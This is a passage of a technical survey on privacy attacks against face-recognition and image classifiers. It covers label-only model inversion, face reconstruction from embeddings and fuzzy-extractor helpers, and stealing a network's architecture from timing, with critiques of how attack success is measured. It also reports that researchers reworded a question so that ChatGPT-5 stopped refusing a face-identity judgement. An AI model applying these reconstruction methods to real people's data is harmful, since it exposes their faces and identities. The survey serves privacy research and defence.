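In the main experiments, α was 0 and each attempt lasted a single step. The new vector s′ is then identical to a, so the agent learns which vector to propose rather than a route through the latent space. Training took 40,000 attempts, and therefore at least 40,000 queries, per person. The attack reached 79% accuracy against a face.evoLVe network trained on CelebA. Raising α gives more varied faces but lowers accuracy.

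The result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Han and colleagues reached the 79% with soft actor-critic, while an older algorithm, DDPG, reached only 38% against the same network. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model's scores are safe to release. More training can also lower accuracy, as it did on PubFig83 with 50 people, where accuracy peaked at 25,000 attempts and then fell as the agent overfitted to the target model. *PPO-MI* (2025) uses proximal policy optimization instead and claims to use queries more efficiently.

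### Finding the middle of a class from labels

With labels alone, the attacker cannot tell whether a small change has improved a face, because the label usually stays the same. BREP-MI, the attack by Kahla and Chen, looks for the places where the label does change. It assumes that a face far from any such boundary is more typical of the person than one near the edge. The search works in the generator's latent space:

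1. The attacker draws random latent vectors until the target model gives one of the faces the target person's label. Call this vector z.
2. The attacker picks 32 random directions and queries the face at distance R from z in each.
3. If some of the 32 faces get another label, the attacker moves z away from them. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions with the wrong label, the new vector is z − (α/32)(u₁ + u₂ + …), where α is the step size.
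4. If all 32 get the right label, the attacker saves z, increases R by 30% and returns to step 2.
5. The search ends when 1,000 rounds pass without success at the current radius.

For a linear classifier, Kahla and Chen prove that the expected direction of movement approaches the true gradient as the sphere's radius grows. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so beyond some radius a larger sphere gives a worse estimate. Their attack on 300 people from CelebA showed both effects. Accuracy was 23% for the vectors saved at the first radius, 2, and 80% at radius 12.55. It was 60% at radius 21.21, which the attack reached for only five people. The attacker has no photographs of the target to check against, so cannot know where to stop. The full attack reached 76%, and a representative face took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries.

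Han and colleagues object that nothing limits the number of queries in step 1. If the model gives a person's label to one in 20,000 generated faces, the attacker will need an average of 20,000 queries before the search begins, more than the search itself requires. For some people, the attacker may never find a first face.

The two groups also got different results from the same attack. On PubFig83, BREP-MI reached 66% in Kahla and Chen's tests and 40% in Han and colleagues' tests, although both groups attacked the same network design, face.evoLVe. When the public images came from FFHQ instead of PubFig83, Kahla and Chen's result rose to 80%, while Han and colleagues' fell to 36%. Kahla and Chen attribute their increase to the larger number of faces in FFHQ, since the public part of PubFig83 contains only 33 people. With 50 targets, the drop from 40% to 36% amounts to two people, so it may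 be due to chance.

Other label-only attacks avoid the search. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* uses the target model's error rate to estimate how far pictures lie from the boundary, converts the distances into artificial score lists, and trains an inversion model on them. *Unstoppable Attack* trains a diffusion model on public pictures and the labels that the target model gives them. The diffusion model makes images by removing noise step by step, and the attacker uses it to generate a face with the target person's label.

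### Copying the model first

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) introduces LOKT, a method that uses queries to the target model to train a surrogate. The attacker has access to the surrogate's gradients and can therefore run any white-box attack on it.

LOKT trains its surrogate on generated faces rather than on public photographs labeled by the target model. Some private people resemble few of the faces in the public set, so a surrogate trained on those photographs has few examples of them and learns their classes badly. LOKT trains a conditional GAN, as PLG-MI does, and adds to the discriminator a classifier that sorts faces by person. The target model labels each generated face, and the classifier learns from that label. The generator learns from the classifier, whose gradients the attacker can compute, and becomes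 better at producing faces for every label. The attacker can invert this classifier directly or use the generated faces to train further surrogates and attack several together.

A surrogate trained on labels ranks faces much as the target does, even though the labels contain no confidence scores. To explain why, Nguyen and colleagues point to earlier research showing that networks learn simple, common patterns first. Faces that show a person's usual features are easy for both networks and get high scores from both. In their measurements, few faces with a high score from the surrogate had a low one from the target.

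LOKT beat BREP-MI by more than 15 percentage points on every benchmark in the LOKT paper and used fewer queries. It also reuses its queries, because one surrogate covers every person the target model can recognise, whereas BREP-MI and RLB-MI start again for each person.

### Similarity scores and face embeddings

In many face recognition systems, the network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Because the system does not choose from a fixed list of people, its owner can enrol new users without retraining. An attack on such a system rebuilds the face of an enrolled user. This is a form of input reconstruction, since the user need not appear in the training data.

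Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, assume that the attacker can submit a picture with a user's ID and see only how similar the two faces are. They build candidate faces from eigenfaces, the patterns that account for most of the variation in a collection of face photographs:

face = μ + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c₁₀₂₄e₁₀₂₄

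Here μ is the average face in FFHQ, each e is an eigenface and the attacker searches for the 1,024 numbers c. At each step, the attacker draws a random direction u and queries the faces at c + u and c − u. If their similarities are S₊ and S₋, the attacker changes c in proportion to

(S₊ − S₋) · u

Each step moves towards whichever face was more similar, and moves further when the difference in similarity is large. This is zero-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from function values alone. The attack makes ten runs of 500 steps and continues the best one for 15,000 more, for a total of 20,000 steps and 40,000 queries per face.

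Razzhigaev and colleagues tested the reconstructions on standard sets of photograph pairs, in which a recogniser must determine whether both pictures show the same person. They replaced one photograph in each matching pair with a reconstruction. When ArcFace was both the system under attack and the recogniser being tested, accuracy on the LFW benchmark was 99.78%, almost the same as with real photographs. FaceNet, which the attack had not used, reached 92.23% on LFW, compared with 99.18% for real photographs, and 83.23% on a benchmark that pairs frontal and side views, compared with 95.74%.

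FaceNet's similarity scores are better evidence than ArcFace's, because the search queries ArcFace and can exploit its quirks. Similarity according to ArcFace kept rising for 45,000 steps, while FaceNet's levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000. FaceNet's scores may still overstate the attack's success, because the pairs of different people used for comparison contain no reconstructions. The attack in this form needs finely graded similarity scores, so it would fail against a system that returned only "match" or "no match".

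### PIPE and the stored embedding

An attacker who steals the database of enrolled users has the embeddings themselves. Encrypting them does not help if the key is stored with them and leaks too. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) studies a protection that needs no secret key. A fuzzy extractor turns an embedding into a secret string r and a helper string p. Someone who later presents a similar face can use p to reproduce r exactly, but p should reveal nothing useful about the face.

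A one-number example shows how Facial-FE, an existing scheme, protects a 512-number embedding. Suppose the enrolled value is 23 and the permitted code points are multiples of 10. The nearest point is 20, so the system stores the offset 20 − 23 = −3 as the helper, along with a hash of the enrolled value, which is hard to reverse. At login the user's value is 26. Adding the offset gives 26 − 3 = 23, and the nearest point is again 20. Subtracting the offset from 20 gives 20 + 3 = 23, the enrolled value, so the hash matches. The real scheme replaces the multiples of 10 with a lattice, a regular grid of points in 8 or 24 dimensions, and processes the embedding in blocks.

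The offset is the weakness because it reveals where each value lies between code points, and across hundreds of values these positions are related to the person's identity. With the 8-dimensional E8 lattice, most coordinates of the code point are zero, so the offset is largely the embedding with its sign reversed.

Prabhakar and colleagues' PIPE attack exploits this. The attacker runs public faces through the protected system, collects the helper produced for each, and trains a diffusion model to generate a face from a helper. Training took about 10 hours for 25,000 steps on A40 GPUs. After that, the attacker needs only the leaked record from the victim's account. Choosing the code point at random does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can approximately recover the old offset by subtracting from the new one its nearest lattice point.

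PIPE was trained on images of 9,177 people from CelebA and tested on images of 1,000 others. An attack counted as successful if the reconstruction passed as the enrolled person.

| Protection | Success, judged by unprotected embeddings | Success, judged by the protected system | Other people's photographs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Facial-FE, E8 lattice | 99.8% | 99.6% | 12.3% |
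| Facial-FE, 24-dimensional Leech lattice | 65.1% | 72.9% | 3.0% |
| The same with random code points | 66.5% | 73.8% | 3.0% |
| Snapper-FE | 0.4% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Three older attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against the version with random code points, which would have made it look safe.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a defence, Snapper-FE, that stores no offset. In the one-number version, the system rounds 23 to 20 and stores only a hash of 20 and the key for computing it. This reduces accuracy, because a login value of 26 now rounds to 30 and fails. The real scheme divides the embedding into 21 blocks and accepts a face if at least 4 match. On CelebA, it accepted 83.5% of genuine users and 4.0% of impostors, compared with 91.1% and 0.6% without protection. Taking several photographs at login and deciding by majority raised the acceptance rate for genuine users above 92% and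 lowered the rate for impostors below 2%.

The experiments provide much stronger evidence that Snapper-FE protects the face than that it protects the account. In the single-photograph version, roughly one stranger's photograph in 25 passes, so someone with the leaked database could find a passing photograph after about 25 tries, though it would show the wrong person. The security proof also assumes that each block remains hard to predict for someone who knows the earlier blocks. With the 32-bit hashes in the implementation, an error of one in a million per block requires about 70 bits of uncertainty in each block. Prabhakar and colleagues did not measure this uncertainty for faces in the real population.

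### Intermediate features in split inference

Some systems use split inference, in which the user's device runs the network's first layers and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. The input image never leaves the device, but the server, or anyone who intercepts the features, can try to reconstruct it. An attacker who knows the weights of the device's layers can search for an image with the same features. An attacker who doesn't know the weights but can query those layers can train an inversion model on pairs of features and images, as Yang and colleagues did using scores instead of features.

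Reconstructing a picture from the outputs of the first convolutional layer is often close to solving a system of linear equations. With 32 kernels and a padded border, the layer turns the 12,288 numbers of a small colour picture into 131,072 sums, each a known combination of 27 pixel values from overlapping patches. If ReLU sets half of the sums to zero, about 65,000 equations remain for 12,288 unknowns. The feature maps also keep the layout of the picture, so an edge in the top left corner produces large values in the top left of some map.

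Later layers lose information for two reasons. Pooling discards the exact position of each feature, and training optimises only for the right answer, so the network can discard lighting, background and pose. Many different images therefore produce nearly the same features, and a reconstruction can only be one plausible image among them. Pixel values become uncertain before identity does, because a face recogniser must preserve identity to give the right answer.

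PIPE recently measured reconstruction from a network's final output, in this case FaceNet's embedding. The embedding has 512 numbers, far fewer than the picture, yet reconstructions from unprotected embeddings passed as the right person for all 1,000 people from CelebA and for 99.9% of those from LFW. A device that ran all of FaceNet and sent only the embedding would still reveal a recognisable face.

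A classifier's scores can also contain detail that a poor reconstruction misses. When Yang and colleagues trained an inversion model on a FaceScrub classifier's own training pictures, its average error on test pictures was 0.107. Adding CelebA faces to the inversion model's training set cut the error to 0.008. The classifier had not changed, so its scores already contained the missing detail.

### What each cut in the output costs the attacker

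Han and colleagues ran white-box, score-based and label-only attacks against the same networks, all trained on CelebA. The figures are attack accuracies.

| Target network and public images | Whole model (KEDMI) | All scores (RLB-MI) | Label only (BREP-MI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CelebA | 70.3% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 76.5% | 80.4% | 72.9% |
| face.evoLVe, CelebA | 74.1% | 79.3% | 72.1% |
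| face.evoLVe, FFHQ | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.0% |

An attacker who saw only the label did 7 to 8 percentage points worse than one who saw all the scores when the public images came from CelebA, and about 2 points worse when they came from FFHQ. Switching the public images from CelebA to FFHQ lowered the attacker's results by more than 30 points at every level of access. LOKT's lead over BREP-MI is larger than the gap between scores and labels, though that lead was measured in separate experiments.

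The table understates the value of gradients because KEDMI dates from 2021 and later white-box attacks do much better. An attacker with the whole model can also ignore the gradients and run RLB-MI, so a lower number in the first column can only be due to a weaker method.

Releasing only the top class and its score falls between the last two columns. RLB-MI would get no signal from most faces, because the service returns the target person's score only when that person ranks first. But the attacker can still use the class to run a label-only attack, so this restriction cannot protect the training data better than releasing only the label.

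A limit on queries can be more effective. At one query per second, RLB-MI's 40,000 queries take about 11 hours per person, and BREP-MI's 10,000 to 16,000 take about three to four and a half hours. At 1,000 queries a day, RLB-MI takes 40 days per person and BREP-MI takes 10 to 16. Attackers who build a surrogate or an inversion model can reuse it for everyone in the training set, so the limit delays them less for each additional person.

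Returning only a label is a far more effective defense for a picture that a user submits. The full list of scores can reveal the angle of a face, but Yang and colleagues reconstructed a more generic face when they used only ten scores. A label gives the attacker only the class, so every photograph that the model assigns to the same person leads to the same reconstruction.

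## Do the reconstructions really show the person?

Most of the success rates in the last two sections are attack accuracies, the share of reconstructed faces that an evaluation model, not a person, classified as the target. Earlier researchers had mostly judged reconstructions by eye, and Zhang and colleagues introduced attack accuracy to score them in large numbers.

The evaluation model has to differ from the target model, because a reconstruction may contain meaningless features that raise only the target model's score. For their face experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a strong face recogniser as the evaluation model. They pre-trained it on a large collection of celebrity photographs and fine-tuned it on the people in the target's training set, whom it identified with 96% accuracy.

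The evaluation model is an independent check only if it and the target model make different mistakes. Both have learned to recognise the same people from the same photographs. If one person has a certain skin texture in those photographs, both models can come to rely on it, and both may give that person's label to a stranger with the same texture. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others that learned a similar task from similar data, even when the networks differ in design. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the designs did not always differ, since the evaluation model and one of the three targets came from the same recogniser, face.evoLVe.

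Shumaker and colleagues use an evaluation model that is more independent of the target model. It has a different architecture, and they train it on public pictures that are not in the target's training set. Such pictures are easy to find for everyday categories, but testing a face recogniser this way would require other photographs of the same private people.

### What the other measures miss

Pixel error and related scores compare a reconstruction with a photograph point by point. A face that is slightly shifted or turned can score badly and still be recognizable. A reconstruction can also score well without revealing the person. A 2026 survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, also titled *SoK*, notes that a high structural similarity score may largely reflect the background.

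Feature distance measures how far a reconstruction is from the average of the person's photographs, using the numbers in the evaluation model's second-to-last layer. A variant, KNN distance, uses the nearest photograph instead of the average. Errors in the evaluation model can affect both measures. In Zhang and colleagues' attacks on VGG16, the meaningless patterns from pixel search had an average feature distance of 2,256, compared with 2,425 for realistic faces generated without the target model.

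The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of pictures. A standard network, InceptionV3, turns each picture into a list of features, and the researcher calculates the mean ν and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖ν₁ − ν₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ )

A low FID means the reconstructions and the real images look alike overall. But shuffling the names attached to the reconstructions would leave FID unchanged, so it cannot show whether a face belongs to the right person. FID can also be misleading about quality. Wen and colleagues found that DeepInversion had a lower, and therefore better, FID on CelebA than Yang and colleagues' inversion model (235 against 358), although only Yang and colleagues' model consistently produced pictures recognisable as faces.

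To compute the knowledge extraction score, the researcher trains a new classifier on the reconstructions and checks how well it recognises real photographs. Wen and colleagues object to this kind of measure because a classifier can learn from pictures that don't resemble the private data. They generated a dataset with a model-stealing method and used it to train an accurate copy of the target model, though the pictures looked nothing like the originals.

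Face verification avoids the shared list of people. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a reconstruction from a face embedding counts as a success if a recogniser other than the one under attack finds it similar enough to the real face. The test is

cos( f(reconstruction), f(photograph) ) ≥ τ

where f computes the second recogniser's embedding. The threshold τ is about 0.11, set where the recogniser wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects faces equally often. Such a recogniser has not learned to sort faces into the target's classes, but it is still a neural network that an unusual face could fool.

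### Wrong faces that both models accept

Ho and colleagues, whose study CVPR 2026 accepted for its Findings, examined how often attack accuracy counts a face that does not look like the target. They call such a face a false positive and compare it with a less familiar kind of adversarial example. Let f(x) be a model's label for a picture x and o(x) the label an ideal observer would give. If x′ is the attacker's picture, the two kinds are:

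- Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x), but o(x′) = o(x). The picture looks the same and the label changes.
- Type I: f(x′) = f(x), but o(x′) ≠ o(x). The picture no longer looks the same and the label stays.

Now let x be a real photograph of person y and r a reconstruction. If r is a false positive for the target model T, then

T(r) = T(x) = y, but o(r) ≠ o(x)

These are the conditions for Type I. Both searches also adjust a picture to raise a fixed model's score for a chosen label. But the formal match follows almost directly from the definitions and does not show that a second model will give the same wrong face that label.

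Ho and colleagues tested that separately. They collected reconstructions that did not show the target person and counted how many the evaluation model still assigned to that person. For comparison, they took an equal number of random photographs from FFHQ, gave each a random name from the private dataset, and counted how often the model's prediction matched the name.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation model | Failed reconstructions accepted | Random natural faces accepted |
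|---|---|---|---|
| *Plug & Play Attacks*, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| *Plug & Play Attacks*, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The last column shows that very little of the problem arises because an evaluation model must always choose an identity. Using an evaluation model with a different architecture from the target's helps only somewhat. The targets were a ResNet-18 for FaceScrub and a VGG16 for CelebA, and MaxViT, whose design is very different from ResNet-18's, still accepted about three quarters of the failures.

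The experiment is good evidence that errors transfer, but weaker evidence about their cause. A failed reconstruction may share the target's age, colouring and face shape without passing as that person, whereas a random face with a random name usually shares none of these. Some acceptances could therefore be due to partial likeness rather than adversarial features. Natural photographs of people who closely resemble the target would have been a stricter comparison.

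### How much the success rates change

Ho and colleagues then re-scored 27 attack setups with Gemini 2.0, a language model that can answer questions about pictures. They treated its answers as correct and found that the evaluation models' false-positive rates ranged from 41.33% to 99.49% in the 23 setups without a defence, and from 14.90% to 40.70% in the four with one. The two setups from the control experiment had slightly different rates this time, 90.09% and 99.49%, and Ho and colleagues do not explain why.

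The false-positive rate is the share of failed reconstructions that the evaluation model accepts. A rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of the counted successes are wrong, because that share also depends on how many reconstructions failed. The last column below, calculated from Ho and colleagues' figures, gives the share of counted successes that Gemini rejected.

| Attack and target | Private and public images | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini | False-positive rate | Counted successes rejected by Gemini |
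|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plug & Play Attacks*, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub, FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% | 71% |
| *Plug & Play Attacks*, MobileNet-V2 | FaceScrub, FFHQ | 83.37% | 47.18% | 80.39% | 51% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | FaceScrub, MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% | 98% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA, CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% | 26% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | CelebA, FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% | 51% |
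| KEDMI, VGG16 | CelebA, FFHQ | 42.47% | 38.07% | 41.33% | 60% |

No attack reached an 80% success rate when Gemini judged the reconstructions. The results also rank differently. MobileNet-V2 looks safer than ResNet-18 by attack accuracy, but Gemini accepted far more of the faces reconstructed from MobileNet-V2. For KEDMI, the two measures give nearly the same overall success rate but often differ on which faces succeeded.

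Attack accuracy also understates how much the choice of public images matters. When PLG-MI's public images came from FFHQ instead of CelebA, its attack accuracy fell by 10 points, and the share of its reconstructions that Gemini accepted fell by 25. Gemini accepted almost none of the reconstructions based on MetFaces, which consists of faces from works of art.

Label-only attacks look stronger by this measure. Gemini accepted 72.91% of the reconstructions that BREP-MI, a label-only attack, produced from a VGG16 trained on CelebA. That is close to the rate for PLG-MI in its best setup, although BREP-MI's attack accuracy was only 80.94%. The comparison is approximate because Ho and colleagues do not state which public images BREP-MI used.

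They conclude that the field has overstated how much these models leak. However, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that an adversarially trained evaluation model can give higher leakage scores for some targets.

### A language model as the judge

Gemini receives each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and answers yes or no to whether they show the same person. Its instructions are to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Ho and colleagues chose a language model because it was trained on broad data and many tasks, and so should share fewer errors with a classifier that distinguishes only 530 or 1,000 people.

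The researchers first tested it on real FaceScrub photographs. Gemini accepted 93.84% of matching faces and rejected 95.59% of non-matching ones. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the time until they removed the wording about identity from the question. Its results were then similar to Gemini's.

Real photographs are easier to judge than reconstructions, so the researchers also compared Gemini's judgments of reconstructions with people's. They took 30 reconstructions from each of ten setups and showed each one to four participants. They kept the 215 of 300 images on which at least three participants agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the faces that people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. The test left out the 85 most disputed images, which were probably the hardest for Gemini too.

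An error rate of 23% matters most when few reconstructions are good. If it applied to the *Plug & Play Attacks* reconstructions from ResNet-18, the true share of likenesses would be about 8%, rather than the 28% that Gemini accepted. But the rate must vary between setups, because a judge that always accepted 23% of wrong faces could not have accepted only 1.56% in the MetFaces setup. Gemini's percentages are therefore better for showing that attack accuracy is inflated than for measuring how much information leaks.

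The usual evaluation models also look less bad when the reference is people's judgements instead of Gemini's. Against human answers, Ho and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 43.70% for the usual evaluation and 15.13% for Gemini. When Gemini's verdicts are the reference, the usual evaluation's rate is higher than 43.70% in 22 of the 23 undefended setups. Ho and colleagues do not explain why Gemini's rate is 15.13% here but 22.88% in their other human comparison. Gemini does better than the usual evaluation either way, but the highest false-positive rates reported for the usual evaluation depend on treating Gemini's verdicts as correct.

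The method is cheap, at about $21 for 71,880 images, and fairly stable. For the ResNet-18 setup, Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08% of the reconstructions, close to Gemini 2.0's 28.37%. Changing the reference photographs made little difference, but rewording the question changed the result by about three points. The method depends on a commercial model whose owner can change it or make it refuse questions about faces.

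A yes-or-no verdict also misses partial leaks, because a reconstruction that doesn't look like the person can still reveal something true about them. Zhang and colleagues used separate classifiers to check whether their reconstructions had the target's visible traits. The reconstructions matched the person's recorded sex 74% of the time, compared with 51% for faces generated without the target model. The figures for glasses were 90% and 78%.

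### A likeness is not a copy

A reconstructed face that everyone recognises shows that an attacker can extract the person's appearance from the model, which is already a privacy breach if the person's photographs were private. But the face need not match any training photograph, so it does not show that a particular photograph was in the training set or reveal what else was in that photograph.

Wen and colleagues define data reconstruction as requiring the attacker to produce as many pictures as the training set contains. Without this limit, an attacker could output every possible picture, which would include the private ones. The attacker may generate extra pictures and discard some, but may not use the private data to decide which to keep. A reconstruction is exact if its distance from the training set is zero, and approximate if the distance is at most some chosen ε.

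Their main sample-level measure has two parts. For each reconstruction, the researcher finds the nearest training picture, then calculates

average distance = mean distance from each reconstruction to its nearest training picture

coverage = (different training pictures that are nearest to some reconstruction) / (all training pictures)

If there are four training photographs and all four reconstructions are nearest to the same one, coverage is 25%, however small the distances are. An attack that copied the whole training set would have zero distance and full coverage.

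None of the ten attacks tested came close to reproducing the training pictures. Against a VGG16 trained on 20,000 CelebA pictures, PLG-MI had a mean squared pixel error of 0.074 even when compared with the nearest photograph, a typical error of about 0.27 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It covered 13.5% of the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues' attack covered 32%, with a slightly larger error of 0.088.

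Neither pixel error nor coverage is enough by itself to show that a reconstruction resembles the person. DeepDream's pictures were poor but had an error of only 0.041, because smooth images avoid large pixel errors. With 1,000 training pictures, the 2015 pixel search reached 100% coverage, although its output barely resembled faces. Wen and colleagues looked for the nearest picture within the same class, so coverage is automatically 100% if each person has only one photograph.

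The number of photographs per person also affects how closely a reconstruction matches a particular photograph. Wen and colleagues took 1,000 CelebA pictures and included each in six training sets, ranging from 1,000 to 20,000 pictures. For each set, they selected the reconstruction with the lowest pixel error against the original, then repeatedly asked the language model GPT-4o which of the six looked most like it. With the generative attack PLG-MI, the reconstruction from the smallest set received a majority of the votes for 325 pictures, and the one from the largest set did so for 68. The trend across the intermediate sizes was uneven, but the other two generative attacks also did best with the smallest set.

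This test favours the attacker because it uses the original to pick the best reconstruction, which a real attacker could not do. It also ranks the six results without showing that any is a good copy. The ranking still fits how the attacks work. They aim for what a person's photographs have in common, and when a class has only one photograph, its typical picture is that private photograph.

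## What does total running time reveal about a network's architecture?

The attacks described so far use the values a network computes. A timing attacker can instead try to work out the network's architecture from its total running time alone. This is plausible because the layers run one after another, and each layer's dimensions determine how much arithmetic it needs.

### Counting the multiplications

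A convolutional layer computes one sum for every position in every output feature map. Each sum needs one multiplication per weight in the kernel, and the kernel spans all the input channels, which are the feature maps from the previous layer or the three colours of the original picture. The number of multiplications is therefore

output width × output height × output channels × filter width × filter height × input channels

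Take a layer with 3×3 kernels that turns 64 channels into 64 channels on a 32×32 map, with a padded border so that the map keeps its size. It needs

32 × 32 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 37,748,736 multiplications

The other common layers are much cheaper:

| Layer | Operations | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Product of the six dimensions above | 3×3, 64 to 64 channels, 32×32 map | 37,748,736 multiplications |
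| Max pooling with k×k windows | (k² − 1) comparisons per output value | 2×2 windows on the resulting 64 maps | 49,152 comparisons |
| Fully connected, m inputs and n outputs | m × n multiplications | The 16,384 pooled values to 10 classes | 163,840 multiplications |

Running time is a poor guide to the number of weights. The fully connected layer in this example has more than four times as many weights as the convolutional layer but needs less than 1% as many multiplications, because it uses each weight only once, while the convolutional layer uses each weight at all 1,024 positions.

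### Why one total fits many designs

If the machine takes a fixed time for each multiplication, the attacker learns at most the total number of multiplications from the running time. Two of the convolutional layers in the example together need 75,497,472 multiplications. A single layer that turns 64 channels into 128 on the same map needs the same number, so the attacker cannot tell from the total whether the network is deeper or wider.

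Real machines also spend some time starting each layer, whatever its size. A better approximation of the running time is

T ≈ aM + bL

where M is the number of multiplications, L is the number of layers, a is the time per multiplication and b is the overhead per layer. Suppose the machine performs 10 billion multiplications a second and needs 0.1 milliseconds to start a layer. The two narrow layers then take 7.75 milliseconds and the single wide one takes 7.65. But a single layer with 130 output channels would take 7.77, slightly longer than the pair. Overhead separates the two original designs without resolving the general ambiguity, because the attacker still has one equation with two unknowns.

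Knowing common designs helps more. Few designers choose 130 channels, since most use powers of two or multiples of them. Many also follow the VGG family of networks, which doubles the number of channels whenever pooling halves the width and height of the map. A 3×3 layer from 128 to 128 channels on a 16×16 map needs 37,748,736 multiplications, the same as the layer in the example. In a network that follows this rule, most convolutional layers take about equally long, so the total time gives a rough estimate of how many there are.

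Parallel hardware makes total running time depend less on the width of a network's layers. If a processor could perform all of a layer's multiplications at once, a wide layer would take the same time as a narrow one, and the total would depend mainly on depth. Actual processors fall between this ideal and doing one multiplication at a time.

### From a running time to a working copy

*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses running time to copy a network. The attacker estimates the target network's depth from its running time, then searches for a network of that depth that performs about as well. The attack was designed to need less computation than existing methods, one of which took 40 days of GPU time to infer the attributes of a simple digit classifier from its outputs.

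The attacker can submit pictures, read the scores and time the answers. The attacker also needs access to the type of processor the target uses, which cloud customers can often rent, and needs to know the distribution of the training data, though not the pictures themselves. Duddu and colleagues propose that the attacker recover a training set through membership inference or data reconstruction, but report no results for that step. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes.

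The researchers timed 100 networks of different depths and widths on an Intel Xeon server processor. They then fitted five kinds of regressor, which are programs that learn from examples to predict a number, to predict depth from running time. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true depths, and R² is the share of the variation in depth that the predictions explain. The last column, the square root of the mean squared error, gives a typical error in layers.

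| Regressor | Mean squared error | R² | Typical error in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector | 7.54 | 0.730 | 2.7 |
| Decision tree | 5.38 | 0.807 | 2.3 |
| Ridge (linear) | 4.47 | 0.840 | 2.1 |
| Boosted decision trees | 4.19 | 0.850 | 2.0 |
| Random forest | 3.77 | 0.865 | 1.9 |

These scores imply that always guessing the average depth would have given a typical error of about 5.3 layers, so timing reduced the uncertainty considerably. In the formal description, the regressors predict depth from time alone, but a caption lists the number of parameters as another input. An attacker would not know that number, so if the regressors used it, the scores overstate what timing reveals.

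With the depth fixed, a reinforcement-learning program called the controller proposes a kernel size of 3 or 5 and a width of 32, 64 or 128 filters for each convolutional layer. The attacker trains each proposed network for 20 passes through the data to reproduce the target's scores, minimising

L = Σ (target's scores − copy's scores)²

The controller receives a reward based on the copy's accuracy and uses it to improve its next proposal. After 50 proposals, the attacker keeps the most accurate network.

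Duddu and colleagues tested the attack on three networks in the style of VGG. The depths include pooling layers.

| True depth | Random forest's estimate | Boosted trees' estimate | Target's test accuracy | Copy's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 88.03% | 86.06% |
| 11 | 10.15 | 10.02 | 89.26% | 85.65% |
| 13 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 90.19% | 85.3% |

All three copies came within five percentage points of their targets. Duddu and colleagues count all three depths as correct, but they always rounded the estimates up. With rounding to the nearest whole number, both regressors would have put the 11-layer network at 10 layers, and the boosted trees would have put the 9-layer network at 8. Given a typical error of about two layers, one would also expect fewer than three correct answers out of three.

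### How much of the success came from timing?

The running time revealed only the network's depth. Everything else came from the search and the training, and the experiment gives little reason to think that knowing the correct depth was essential.

The search could not have proposed any of the three targets. All three use max pooling, which the copies replace with convolutions that skip positions, and the two deeper targets have layers with 256 filters, twice the maximum the search allowed. The copy of the 9-layer network has eight convolutional layers and about 535,000 parameters, while the target has six convolutional layers and 309,000 parameters. The attack produced networks with accuracy similar to the targets', which is a weaker result than extracting their architectures.

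Accuracy also depended only slightly on depth. The targets' accuracy rose by about two points between 9 and 13 layers. The copy of the 9-layer network reached 86.06%, which was closer to the 13-layer target's accuracy than that target's own copy came. The two copies learned from different targets' scores, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a search at the wrong depth might have done as well. Duddu and colleagues could have shown what timing added by running such a search, or by training a standard network on the target's scores without any search, but they did neither.

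They argue that knowing the depth makes the search manageable. With six options per convolutional layer, there are about 1.7 million possible designs with eight such layers and 2.2 billion with twelve. If an attacker would otherwise consider every number of layers up to twelve, learning that there are eight rules out more than 99.9% of the designs. But learning that there are twelve rules out only 17%, because most of the possible designs have twelve. In either case, the search tries 50 networks, a tiny fraction of the remaining designs.

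The full attack also needs more queries than its timing step alone. Duddu and colleagues stress that estimating the depth takes a constant number of queries, whatever the size of the network. They averaged 20 runs for each time they reported. Training a copy on the target's scores, however, takes one query per training picture, or 50,000 for the full CIFAR-10 training set.

Their timings also show that a network's width can distort an estimate of its depth. A standard VGG16, with 16 layers of weights, took 0.60 seconds, and a standard VGG19 took 0.76. Another VGG16 with more parameters took 0.86 seconds, longer than the deeper VGG19.

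The times for the three target models are harder to explain. The formula above gives about 38.7 million multiplications for the 9-layer network and about 43.4 million for the 11-layer one, an increase of 12%, but the measured time nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.107 seconds. Duddu and colleagues do not discuss the jump. Some property of their software or processor must have strongly influenced the times, so their regressors may not work on a different setup, even for networks that perform the same arithmetic.

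### Recognising a known design

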